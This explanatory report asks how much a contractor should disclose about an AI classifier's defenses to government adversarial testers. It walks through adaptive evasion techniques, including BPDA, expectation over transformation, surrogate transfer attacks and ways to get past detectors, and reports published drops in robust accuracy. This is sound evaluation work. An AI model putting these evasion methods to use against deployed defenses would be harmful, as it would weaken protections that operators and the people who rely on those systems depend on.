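# Vendor disclosure of AI defense internals to government adversarial testers

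## What it means to test a defended AI model, and why testers ask how the defense works

In adversarial testing, people act as an enemy and try to make an AI model fail. The US Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025) buys AI models from contractors, and some of those models have a built-in defense meant to keep their answers correct when someone tampers with their inputs. Government testers have to find out whether the defense works. To do that well, they usually want to know how it works, but the contractor may not want to tell them. How much the contractor should disclose is partly a technical question about how attacks on machine learning succeed and partly a legal question about who owns what.

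Suppose a contractor sells the military a classifier that labels photographs from a drone's camera as, for example, tank, truck or ambulance. To defend the classifier, the contractor adds a step that cleans up each photograph and adds a little random noise before the classifier processes it. The contractor also uses a special training method and sets a confidence threshold below which the system returns "unsure" instead of a label. The classifier and its defense together are called a defended model. The defense internals are the defense's code, parameters, random distributions, thresholds, training method and training data.

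### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, often slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the idea to 2004, when researchers got spam past simple filters by changing a few well-chosen words while keeping the message readable. According to NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, two groups independently found an efficient way in 2013 to compute such changes for neural networks, the kind of model behind most image recognition. Later experiments altered physical objects, and one team fooled a sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on road signs. In the drone case, an adversarial example might be a photograph of a tank that any analyst would recognize but the classifier labels a truck.

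A test needs a stated limit on what the attacker may change, because an attacker with no limit can always win, for example by replacing a picture of a tank with a picture of a truck. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, gives the usual definition. An altered version $x'$ of an original input $x$ is an adversarial example if the model gets it wrong and $\mathcal{D}(x,x') \le \epsilon$, where $\mathcal{D}$ is some measure of distance and $\epsilon$ (epsilon) is the attacker's budget. For images, the distance is often the largest change to any single pixel value. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker may raise or lower a color value on the usual 0 to 255 scale by at most 8, which most people would not notice.

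Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly when the attacker makes the worst allowed change to each. For $n$ test photographs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with correct labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$ and a defended model $f$, the true figure is

$$R(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x_i,x')\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x')=y_i\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the label is right and 0 when it is wrong. The minimum runs over every permitted alteration, so a photograph scores 1 only if no permitted alteration makes the model mislabel it. Carlini and colleagues write the same idea as a worst-case loss, averaged over inputs. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, their quantity is the share of inputs the attacker can make the model get wrong, and robust accuracy is 1 minus that share.

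For a drone, the pixel budget is a rather rough stand-in for the real threat, because an enemy on the ground cannot edit the camera's pixels but can paint the tank or throw something over it. Still, Carlini and colleagues think it almost certain that a model which fails under small pixel changes will also fail under more realistic ones. But a model that scores well on the pixel test may still fail when the tank is painted.

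### Why a test gives only an upper bound

Nobody can compute that minimum by trying every permitted alteration. A small color photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 color values, and a limit of 8 steps up or down allows up to 17 settings for each, or about $17^{30{,}000}$ permitted alterations. Random sampling does not help much either, because it can miss rare failures that an enemy, who does not choose at random, might find. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random tries have just under a 0.1% chance of turning up a failure.

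What testers do instead is run a set of attacks $A$, each of them a procedure for searching out a harmful alteration, and count the photographs that survive all of them:

$$R(\epsilon)\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{a\in A}\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i))=y_i\big].$$

Here $a(x_i)$ is the altered photograph that attack $a$ produces. The right-hand side is the robust accuracy the testers report. It cannot be lower than the true robust accuracy, because the attacks in $A$ try only some of the permitted alterations.

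In a made-up example, the drone classifier labels 940 of 1,000 untouched photographs correctly. A first attack fools it on 200 of those, leaving 740 correct, and the testers record 74%. A second attack fools it on 500, including 150 that the first attack had also changed successfully, so the total fooled rises to 550 and the figure drops to 39%. A third attack might lower it to 5% or leave it unchanged, but no further attack can raise it. The 74% was therefore an upper bound on robustness, and how close it was to the true figure depended on the quality of the first attack.

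Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) observe in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. For some suitably designed models, researchers can prove that no alteration within the budget changes the answer on a given photograph, which gives a lower bound on robustness. But the guarantee covers only the photographs somebody has checked, and in 2019 the best unproven defenses still had far higher estimated robustness than any provable one. In 2025, NIST judged that the machine-learning methods in wide use have no proofs as strong as those cryptographers are used to, and that most protections are adopted because they appear to work. For most defended models, then, the evidence of robustness consists of failed attacks, and its strength depends on how strong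 those attacks were.

### Static attacks, adaptive attacks and gradient masking

Testers run a static attack unchanged against any defense, but they design an adaptive attack for a particular defense, using knowledge of how it works. Carlini and colleagues judge tests with non-adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility." They reason that every existing attack was developed and tuned against the defenses of its time, so it has a good chance of running badly, or not at all, against a new one.

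Most standard attacks follow the gradient, which gives, for each pixel value, the direction and rate at which a small change would raise the model's error. The attacker computes the gradient for the photograph of the tank, nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the error, pulls back any pixel that has changed more than the test allows, and repeats, typically for a hundred to a thousand rounds. Suppose the contractor's cleaning step rounds every pixel value to a coarse scale. A tiny nudge usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the computed gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attack has no direction to follow. The testers then report high robust accuracy, although all the alterations that fool the classifier may still exist.

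Researchers call this gradient masking. The defense hides or distorts the slopes that attacks follow, so it looks robust when it isn't. Athalye and colleagues found three design features that produce it. Some defenses contain steps with no usable slope, such as rounding. Others randomize, so the slope computed on one run misleads on the next. Still others run the input through so many successive computations that the slope becomes too small or too large to use. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference, all presented as able to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the system, and found that seven relied on masking. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

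The problem persists eight years later. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defenses that compress an image and rebuild it before classification, describes one that does well against attacks using its own gradients but fails against attacks that ignore them. Masking can also arise unintentionally, in models with no defense. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in models trained on voting data and traces them to rounding errors in the arithmetic of ordinary software and graphics chips. A contractor may therefore sincerely believe a high score and still be wrong. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, no single procedure yet deals with masking across fixed, randomized, multimodal and agent-based systems.

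A defense may be masking its gradients if attack results break any of these expectations. A larger budget should always let the attacker succeed more often, and an unlimited budget should reduce the model's accuracy to zero. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed. An attack that uses the gradient should beat one that doesn't, and when it loses, masking is the likely explanation. This last comparison is among the most informative, but testers can make it only if they have access to the gradients.

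### How much the tester can see

With white-box access, testers can see the whole system. In the drone case, they would have the trained parameters, the code of the cleaning step, the distribution of the random noise, the threshold, and the training method and data. With black-box access, they can only submit photographs and see the labels, perhaps with confidence scores. Grey-box access covers everything in between. Testers might know the network's architecture but not its parameters, or have the classifier itself but know only that photographs are cleaned first.

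Black-box attackers still have effective methods. Biggio and Roli point out that even a so-called zero-knowledge attacker knows the task and the kind of input, and can guess from these what sort of data the model was trained on. The attacker can estimate the model's gradients by submitting many slightly different photographs. He can also train a substitute model, attack that, and try the results on the real target, which often works because different models tend to share weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues had found that totals above 100,000 queries were not unusual, but NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. Randomized defenses caused the most trouble. In 2019 the best gradient-free attacks did poorly against them, so a black-box test could make a randomized model look more robust than it was.

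Having access to a defense's internals is separate from adapting an attack to the defense. Testers can have full access and still run a ready-made attack, or have none and adapt their attack by guessing how the defense works. However, a white-box tester, who has access, can do everything a black-box tester can. A defense that survives a competent white-box test should therefore also survive attackers who know less, while a good black-box result does not show what a better-informed attacker would achieve.

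### Kerckhoffs's principle

Nineteenth-century military cryptographers faced a version of the argument that a black-box test is realistic because the enemy will not have the contractor's files either. In *La cryptographie militaire*, an 1883 article on ciphers for the French army, Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher system. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. He meant the secrecy of the tables, code dictionaries and machines, not of the key, which the correspondents could change at will. He reasoned that an army issues its equipment to many people and that any engagement may compromise it. He urged the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighboring countries were free to copy.

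*Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern statement that security must lie only in the choice of keys, and that designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. The mathematician Claude Shannon's version was "the enemy knows the system." A contractor can satisfy the principle and still keep a design confidential, provided the design would remain secure if it became known.

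Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They argue that a defense should assume an attacker who knows everything about how it works, since it is unreasonable to expect the algorithm to stay secret. They allow the defender a small secret if he can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Noise that the drone software draws afresh for every photograph is acceptable, as long as the testers know its distribution. A single fixed noise pattern added to the model's outputs is not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the outputs he expected from those he gets. By the same standard, the trained parameters look like a poor choice of secret, because retraining a model takes time and money, and NIST lists extracting a model's details through queries as an established class of attack. Some secrets do slow an attacker down,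 and contractors have arguments for keeping them, but a test that relies on the attacker's ignorance does not measure the strength of the defense itself.

### Who builds, buys and tests

The contractor builds the classifier and its defense and is the first to test them. A program office, led by a program manager, buys the system for one of the armed services and negotiates what the contractor must hand over, along with the rest of the contract. Developmental testers look for faults early enough to fix them. An office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering wrote the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) for these testers. Each service also has an operational test agency, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, which later tests the system under realistic conditions and judges whether it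 is fit for use. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who sits above these agencies, sets policy for operational tests and oversees those of selected programs. Congress created the Director's office in 1983 out of concern, according to CBS News, that the Pentagon lacked a clear and independent view of how its weapons performed. Any of these tests becomes an acceptance test when its result decides whether the government takes delivery of the system or fields it.

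The Director's office has less capacity than it used to. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut nearly 100 civilian posts there in 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. In February 2026, the office's oversight list included 15 of the roughly 110 programs on one of the department's fast acquisition tracks, according to Scanlon's *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

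Short staffing matters because testers who lack a defense's code must rebuild it before they can attack it properly, which is slow. In the study of the 2018 conference defenses, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as evaluating them, even though they had published descriptions to work from. Government testers of a commercial product may have only marketing material. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) accordingly has operational testers work with the program manager on contract terms that would give the testers access to model architectures, trained parameters and training methods.

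Those items may be most of what the contractor has to sell. It may have developed the defense with its own money, and may fear that a competitor will learn the method through a government laboratory or an outside adviser. It can assert that the details are proprietary, and the contract may give the government no right to them. The testers can then only submit photographs and read the labels the model returns. They report an upper bound on the model's robustness without knowing how far below it the true figure is.

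## How testers use knowledge of preprocessing, randomization and training

If the contractor opens its files, the testers look first for the parts that would stop a standard attack. In the drone's case these are the cleaning step, the random noise, the special training and the threshold for "unsure." Testers have a known remedy for each, but every remedy requires a specific piece of information. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to thirteen published defenses. The researchers read each paper and then the source code, guessed where the defense might fail, and only then wrote an attack. They had the code for all thirteen, and some weak points were visible only in the code. They concluded that nobody can automate this work, because each defense needs an attack tuned to it.

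### Preprocessing

The defended model computes $f(g(x))$, where $x$ is the photograph, $g$ is the cleaning step and $f$ is the classifier behind it. Software finds a gradient in two passes. On the forward pass, it runs the photograph through $g$ and then $f$. On the backward pass, it works from the output back to the pixels, multiplying together the slopes of all the steps. If $g$ rounds the pixel values, its slope is zero, which makes the whole product zero.

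Athalye and colleagues get around this with backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The forward pass stays as it is, and on the backward pass the tester swaps the troublesome step for a smooth function that does roughly the same thing. Many cleaning steps return a photograph much like the one they received, so $g(x)\approx x$. The simplest stand-in is then the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. At a photograph $\hat{x}$ this gives

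$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The tester cleans the photograph, computes the bare classifier's gradient at the cleaned version, and applies the resulting change to the uncleaned version. Each change is slightly inaccurate, so the attack often needs more rounds than an ordinary one. The tester still has to run the real cleaning step in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues replaced it with an approximation in both passes, the attack became many times weaker against one defense and failed completely against another. A tester who has only a rough imitation of the cleaning step is therefore considerably worse off than one who can run the real one.

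Suppose a toy classifier has 100 inputs, all at 0.5, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Its score is the weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and is currently 0.8 above the threshold at which the label flips. The attacker may change each input by at most 0.06. The worst permitted change moves every input by the full 0.06 in the direction that lowers the score, which reduces it by $100\times0.1\times0.06=0.6$. Because this is less than 0.8, no permitted change can flip the label.

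Now the contractor adds a step that rounds each input to the nearest 0.1. An input moved from 0.5 to 0.56 reaches the classifier as 0.6, and one moved to 0.44 reaches it as 0.4, so rounding enlarges every change from 0.06 to 0.1. The score drops by $100\times0.1\times0.1=1.0$ and the label flips, which means the defense has made the model easier to fool. A standard gradient attack would miss this because the rounding step has zero slope at 0.5, so the attack never changes the inputs. The testers would then record that the defense held. With BPDA, the gradient is the list of weights, and one step of 0.06 against their signs flips the label.

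The testers could also have found this alteration without BPDA. Suppose they attack the bare classifier and find the pattern of 0.06 moves that lowers its score the most. The pattern fails there but succeeds when they submit it to the defended model. This is a transfer attack, meaning an attack built on one model and tried on another. Testers run it as a standard check because it takes little effort and needs no gradient through the defense. If it beats the direct attack, something is probably masking the gradient. That happened with thermometer encoding, a defense that turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. Its designers' white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, but examples transferred from another model lowered it to 67%. To run this check on the drone, the testers would need the classifier without its cleaning step, or a good copy of the classifier.

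A tester without the internals could still make progress on the toy model if the model returned its score. Nudging one input by 0.01 would change nothing, but nudging it by 0.06 would move the score by 0.01, and a hundred such probes would reveal the whole pattern. A tester who knew the rounding interval would skip the small nudges and would also know that moving 81 of the inputs by just over 0.05 is enough. If the model returned only a label, none of the single nudges would have a visible effect.

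The identity function is a poor stand-in for some steps. Thermometer encoding changes the form of the data, so Athalye and colleagues instead used a smooth ramp that yields the encoding's ones and zeros when rounded down. They could write it only because they knew the encoding. *Keep It Real* compares several attacks on image compression, including one that uses the identity as a stand-in and one that uses a neural network trained to imitate the compressor. The two most effective attacks used the neural network and exact gradients. To train such a network, testers need many images from before and after the step, so they must be able to run the step by itself.

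Inspecting the output of a preprocessing step can also show that a convenient assumption is wrong. The defense ME-Net deletes random pixels and then reconstructs the image, which is supposed to bring it close to the original. Tramèr and colleagues inspected the output of one version and found roughly the image with the deleted pixels still missing.

Other obstacles are unintended results of how a defense was programmed. One defense, which combined several networks using an error-correcting code, had a reported accuracy of 57% under attack. In its source code, Tramèr and colleagues found a chain of exponentials and logarithms that made the computed gradient numerically unstable. They removed it, changed the quantity the attack maximizes, added a few routine refinements, and brought accuracy below 5%. Another defense, which compressed images with a Fourier transform, had no problematic step.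 After Tramèr and colleagues rewrote it in software that computes gradients automatically, the median successful attack changed 14.8 pixels, about as many as for an undefended model.

Masking can also occur without rounding or compression. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in models that are differentiable from end to end. Testers therefore still need to run the usual checks when a contractor assures them that its preprocessing is fully differentiable.

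The hardest preprocessors to test are probably purifiers built on diffusion models, a kind of image generator. A purifier adds noise to the photograph and then removes it over dozens of steps, which is meant to remove any adversarial alteration as well. Every step has a gradient, but storing all the intermediate computations for the backward pass takes a lot of memory, so early tests used approximate gradients. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, store only the intermediate images and noise and recompute each step when the backward pass reaches it. This gives exact gradients but takes more computing time. The designers of DiffPure, a well-known purifier, had reported 71% robust accuracy on small images at a budget of 8/255. Du and colleagues measured 46%, or 43% when they averaged each answer over 50 purifications.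 The attacks may also have differed in other ways, so better gradients may not explain the whole gap.

*ADBM* (2024) reviews three rounds of tests on the same purifier and finds fault with each. The first two relied on approximate gradients, and the third used exact gradients but too few steps or too few random draws. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), a study of purifiers for web pages that AI agents read, the attack uses exact gradients through every denoising step and BPDA only for JPEG compression. When the attack ran longer, with one fresh restart, one purifier's accuracy fell by another 2.5 points and a second one's by 15. At a budget of 128/255, enough to turn any page a uniform gray, accuracy was still 30% and 35%. Lucky guesses may explain part of that, but testing with a careful, full-access attack can evidently still overestimate a purifier's accuracy.

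### Randomization

If the drone software adds fresh noise to every photograph, an alteration that works against one draw of noise may fail against the next. Testers therefore look for an alteration that works on average. Let $t$ be a random transformation that the defense draws from a distribution $T$. Expectation over transformation (EOT) follows the gradient of the model's average output, which equals the average of the gradients:

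$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,f(t(x))\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,\nabla_x f(t(x))\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

In each round, the tester draws $n$ transformations, computes a gradient for each, and changes the photograph slightly in the direction of their average. If the random step also has no usable gradient, the tester combines this averaging method, called expectation over transformation (EOT), with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

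The formula includes the distribution $T$ but not the particular draw the software will make in the field, so testers need to know only the distribution. One defense rescaled each image to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which allows 12,528 combinations. Its designers attacked a small fixed set of these, reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues instead sampled from the distribution and reduced accuracy to zero, counting an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten trials.

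Testers can defeat a randomized defense by knowing only the range its random values come from. One speech-recognition defense compared the transcript of a whole recording with the transcript of its opening part, which ended at a random point between 20% and 80% of the way through. Tramèr and colleagues built recordings that passed the comparison at 25%, 50% and 75%, and found that they also passed at the points in between.

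Testers who have to guess the distribution may guess wrong. The defense in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) applies random shifts of up to 7, and the attack averages over ten shifts per round with the same maximum. An attacker who assumed a maximum of 3 would have prepared for only a fraction of the shifts the defense applies. Leaving out the averaging is worse. Tramèr and colleagues reduced ME-Net's accuracy to 35% using BPDA without averaging, and to 15% when they averaged over 40 draws per round.

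It also helps if the testers can switch the randomness off. Carlini and colleagues advise fixing a single random draw and checking that the attack succeeds against it. If it fails, the attack is probably faulty. Once it works, the testers can gradually restore the randomness and watch the success rate begin to fall.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, show how such a diagnosis goes. The defense takes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network by a special voting rule. When the researchers plotted the model's error around an image, they saw a surface full of spikes. With the randomness fixed, the surface became much smoother but still had a dip in which an attack could get stuck. They traced the remaining masking to the voting rule, replaced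 it with a plain average, attacked that version, and transferred the results to the real defense. Accuracy on one set of small images went down as follows:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| Off-the-shelf set of attacks | 61.8% |
| Standard gradient attack, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, transferred from the version without the voting rule | 32.6% |
| With EOT added | 27.5% |
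| With further steps and draws and a different loss function | 11.3% |

Of the steps after the off-the-shelf attacks, removing the voting rule lowered accuracy the most, and a tester needs the code to do that. Zhang and colleagues also tested the original attack. They retrained the model's last layer so that every image had an adversarial example within the budget, then counted how often the attack found one. It succeeded only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support the published claim. This check requires the model's parameters.

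Testers make mistakes too. An earlier version of the same study contained incorrect results because a bug had let the attack exceed its budget tenfold. One of the defense's designers found the bug. The researchers now save the altered images and have a separate program test them against the original defense. Contractors may be best placed to spot a faulty attack, which gives them their own reason to want a detailed exchange with the testers.

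Randomness also makes it harder to say what counts as a successful attack. Suppose an altered photograph of a tank fools the model on 30% of submissions. A tester who submits it once will probably record that the defense held. An enemy who gets ten independent tries fails every time with probability $0.7^{10}\approx0.03$, so at least one try succeeds about 97% of the time. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule. If the model labels a given photograph correctly with probability $p$ on each submission, it does so $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$, which shrinks as $N$ grows unless $p$ is 1. A model without randomness gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the photograph doesn't help the enemy.

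For the drone, ten tries may take less than a second, because the camera records many frames and the software may draw fresh noise for each. Whether this helps the enemy depends on how the software combines the ten labels. If a single wrong label is enough to do harm, the enemy succeeds 97% of the time. If the software reports a label only when at least six of the ten frames produce it, it reports the wrong label less than 5% of the time. The testers therefore need to know the rule for combining labels and whether the noise draws are independent. Software that computed its noise from the photograph itself would give a resubmitted photograph the same label every time.

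Du and colleagues warn that testers can also overstate an attack's strength if they count an image as broken the first time a random draw goes against the defense. They instead score the average answer over many purifications. It is probably best to report the success rate per draw and the number of tries an attacker would get, so that readers can work out the attacker's overall chance of success.

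Lucas and colleagues go further and argue that designers should avoid randomness where they can. They fixed the seed, the number that determines the random draws, in three randomized defenses and found that most of the robustness remained. DiffPure scored 88% in its original form, 67% with one fixed noise pattern, and 88% when it alternated among three patterns. Du and colleagues' much lower figures for DiffPure suggest that the attack was too weak both with and without fixed noise, so this comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, a version with a fixed seed is easy for a contractor to supply and much easier to test. The evaluation in *PurSAMERE* (2026) uses one fixed seed for both the purifier and the attack.

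### Training

Testers attack the finished model, but they still benefit from knowing how the contractor trained it, because the training method affects how they should attack. The loss function is the measure of error that training reduces, and most attacks try to increase a standard version of it. If the contractor trained with an unusual one, the standard attack may push in an unhelpful direction. Tramèr and colleagues studied one defense that trained its network to place each image near a fixed point for its class, then chose the class whose point was nearest. Measured the usual way, its score for the leading class was near 0 and the rest were near −200, and attacks that use the standard loss work badly with gaps that wide. Accuracy under those attacks was 24%. When the researchers instead moved each image straight toward the point of another class, which required knowing the points, accuracy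 fell below 0.5%.

The best-established defense is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. The result depends on the attack used to generate them. The model with thermometer encoding was trained against a seven-step attack that worked poorly against the encoding, and its reported accuracy was 80%. Athalye and colleagues' BPDA attack reduced this to 30%, whereas adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50%. The encoding had made the training less effective by weakening the attack used in it. ME-Net shows the same pattern, with 32% when combined with adversarial training and over 40% for adversarial training alone. Testers who know which attack the contractor used in training can tell immediately whether to expect this problem.

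Testers also need to know the perturbation budget used in adversarial training. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) reports that adversarial training helped a file-type classifier only against changes up to the size used in training. Beyond that size, attacks succeeded almost every time. If the drone's contractor trained at 8/255 and proposes a test at 8/255, the testers will see the model at its best. They would want to test somewhat larger changes and other kinds of change, because training against small changes to every pixel, as Athalye and colleagues note, gives only limited protection under other measures of distance.

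Developers usually save several versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. A checkpoint from before the defensive training gives testers a baseline, and possibly an easier model on which to build transfer attacks. How the contractor chose the final checkpoint also matters. If it kept the one that scored best on the test photographs, as Nasr and colleagues did in their experiment with adversarial training, that score is likely to be slightly too high.

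Versions of a defense with single components removed can help testers decide when to stop looking for a stronger attack. After their best attack on ME-Net, Tramèr and colleagues attacked its classifier without the preprocessing and could not get accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged images had evidently made the classifier somewhat robust. They concluded that no attack on the full defense was likely to do much better than theirs.

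A description of the training data lets the testers choose photographs from outside it. It may also point to gaps in the defense. Du and colleagues found that a diffusion purifier protects unfamiliar kinds of images only to the extent that they resemble its training data. If the contractor's purifier was trained on ordinary street-level photographs, the testers should not assume that it works on aerial ones.

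### Surrogate models

If the contractor describes the training but won't release the parameters, the testers can train a surrogate model the same way, using more information than a black-box attacker has when training a substitute. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Ge, Chau and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker who knows the architecture, the defense, the training algorithm and the kind of data, but not the parameters. It describes this assumption as realistic and consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle.

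Their method is more thorough than attacking a single copy. They trained sixteen models from one recipe and built adversarial examples to fool eight of them at once. They kept only the examples that also fooled at least five of another seven, then tried these on the last model, which served as the target. Fooling eight models takes a larger alteration than fooling one. For undefended models on one set of small color images, the average distance between the original and altered images rose from 0.17 to 0.25. The success rate counts only the examples that passed the filter, so it applies to an attacker who can pick his best attempts. Testers who want to measure robust accuracy have to count the discarded examples as failed attacks.

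Testers can't be sure how closely a surrogate will match the real model. When Nasr and colleagues replaced the real parameters with a single surrogate trained from a different random start, their success rate fell by more than half. Training more surrogates brought it back close to the original level. It fell again when the real model also used secret preprocessing, and they needed up to 4,096 surrogates to recover. Tramèr and colleagues are less hopeful, because two networks with the same architecture can differ a lot internally and the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. A transfer attack that succeeds on 50% of photographs still leaves the model right on as many as 50%, so it cannot refute a contractor's claim of 40% robust accuracy. Nasr and colleagues did better than that, but with a model that sorts files from a short sample of bytes. Training thousands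 of surrogates for a large image model would take far more computation, and the testers would still need similar training data.

### Detectors

The drone's confidence threshold is a simple detector. More elaborate detectors compute some other score but also compare it with a threshold. An adversarial example must therefore get the wrong label while keeping its score on the accepted side of the threshold. Testers who don't know how the detector computes the score will often produce examples that fool the classifier but also set off the detector.

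One detector that Tramèr and colleagues examined adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the model's scores shift too much. It can detect standard attacks that stop as soon as the label changes, because a little noise changes the label back. It can also detect attacks that push the model to unusually high confidence, because noise lowers that confidence. Knowing the detector's formula, the researchers altered an image until the model's scores matched those for an ordinary image from another class. The detector, whose designers had claimed it caught 71% of attacks, caught 17%. When the researchers also averaged over the noise, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT), it caught none, while still rejecting some ordinary images by mistake. The designers had also tried EOT, but with the standard loss function, and it had helped little.

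A detection rate means little without the threshold, because a detector that rejects everything catches every attack. Designers usually set the threshold to allow a certain rate of false alarms. At 5%, the drone software would return "unsure" for 50 of every 1,000 untouched photographs. Another defense had a separate detector for each class and used only the one for the class it predicted. Its designers tested it by trying to fool all the detectors for wrong classes at once, which wasted much of the attack's budget. Tramèr and colleagues targeted only the detector that the defense would use, and reduced accuracy from 30% to 11% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the contractor later changes the threshold, the result no longer applies and the testers have to repeat the attack.

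The testers and the program office should also agree beforehand on how to count an answer of "unsure." An analyst may prefer it to a wrong label, but an enemy who wants a tank to go unreported may be just as satisfied with "unsure" as with "truck."

Some systems use a detector to decide how to process an input. In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), a gate decides which recordings to purify, and the attack averages its gradients over the whole sequence, including the gate. Testers who left out the gate would be attacking a different system. The study skipped this adaptive attack for one rival defense because each run requires three rounds of purification, so testers may not run a complete test even when they have full disclosure.

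### What each item is for

Testers who have the parameters, the code and the distribution of the random steps can work out much of the rest for themselves. Those who have only the training recipe must build surrogates and accept a looser upper bound. Athalye and colleagues think that any convincing test should assume an attacker who knows at least the architecture and the training algorithm and can submit queries. For the drone classifier, a full request might look like this:

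| Item | What testers do with it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing code that runs by itself | Compute exact gradients or choose a stand-in for BPDA | Gradients are zero or misleading, and the model looks too robust |
| Classifier without its preprocessing | Build transfer attacks as a check for masking | Testers lose one of their cheapest checks |
| Trained parameters, including any purifier's | Compute gradients; retrain the last layer to check the attack | Testers depend on surrogates or on large numbers of queries |
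| Distribution of each random step | Average over the right draws with EOT | Alterations fail against draws the testers did not expect |
| A way to fix the random seed | Separate the effect of randomness from faults in the attack | A broken attack can pass for a strong defense |
| Rule for combining repeated answers | Turn a success rate per draw into a rate for the whole system | A 30% rate per draw could mean 97% or less than 5% |
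| Training loss function | Choose what the attack should maximize | The attack may push in an unhelpful direction |
| Attack and budget used in training | Look for weak training; test beyond the training budget | Testers may see the model only at its best |
| Checkpoints and versions without single components | Set a baseline, find the source of any robustness, decide when to stop | Testers cannot tell which part of the defense does the work |
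| Training data, or a good description of it | Train surrogates; choose photographs new to the model | Surrogates transfer poorly, and test photographs may overlap with training |
| Detector's score, threshold and false-alarm rate | Build examples that fool classifier and detector together | The detector catches clumsy attacks and seems better than it is |

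## How much test results change when the attack is fitted to the defense

To measure how much disclosure helps testers, one could give two equally skilled teams the drone classifier, the same computers and the same number of weeks, but give only one team the contractor's files. Researchers have rarely run such an experiment. Most published comparisons put a defense's original score next to its score after a later attack, and the later attackers usually had more experience and computing time as well as more knowledge. The drops are often very large, but only part of each comes from knowing how the defense works.

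### Image defenses, 2017 to 2020

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) came fairly close to the ideal experiment. They attacked ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, assuming up to three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data, so he trains a copy and attacks that. A perfect-knowledge attacker has all of this information. Carlini and Wagner recorded how often the attacks worked and how much they had to change each image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

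One detector was a classifier retrained with an extra class for adversarial examples. On images of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the zero-knowledge attacks. With perfect knowledge, every attack succeeded, and the average change needed was 2.26, compared with 2.05 for an undefended classifier. With limited knowledge, 98% succeeded, but the attacker needed larger changes, averaging 5.3, to make up for not having the model's parameters. The detector accounts for little of that increase, because an attack built on a copy of an undefended model already needed 5.1. A test that capped changes at 3 would probably have shown the detector failing against the attacker with perfect knowledge and holding up much better against the attacker with limited knowledge.

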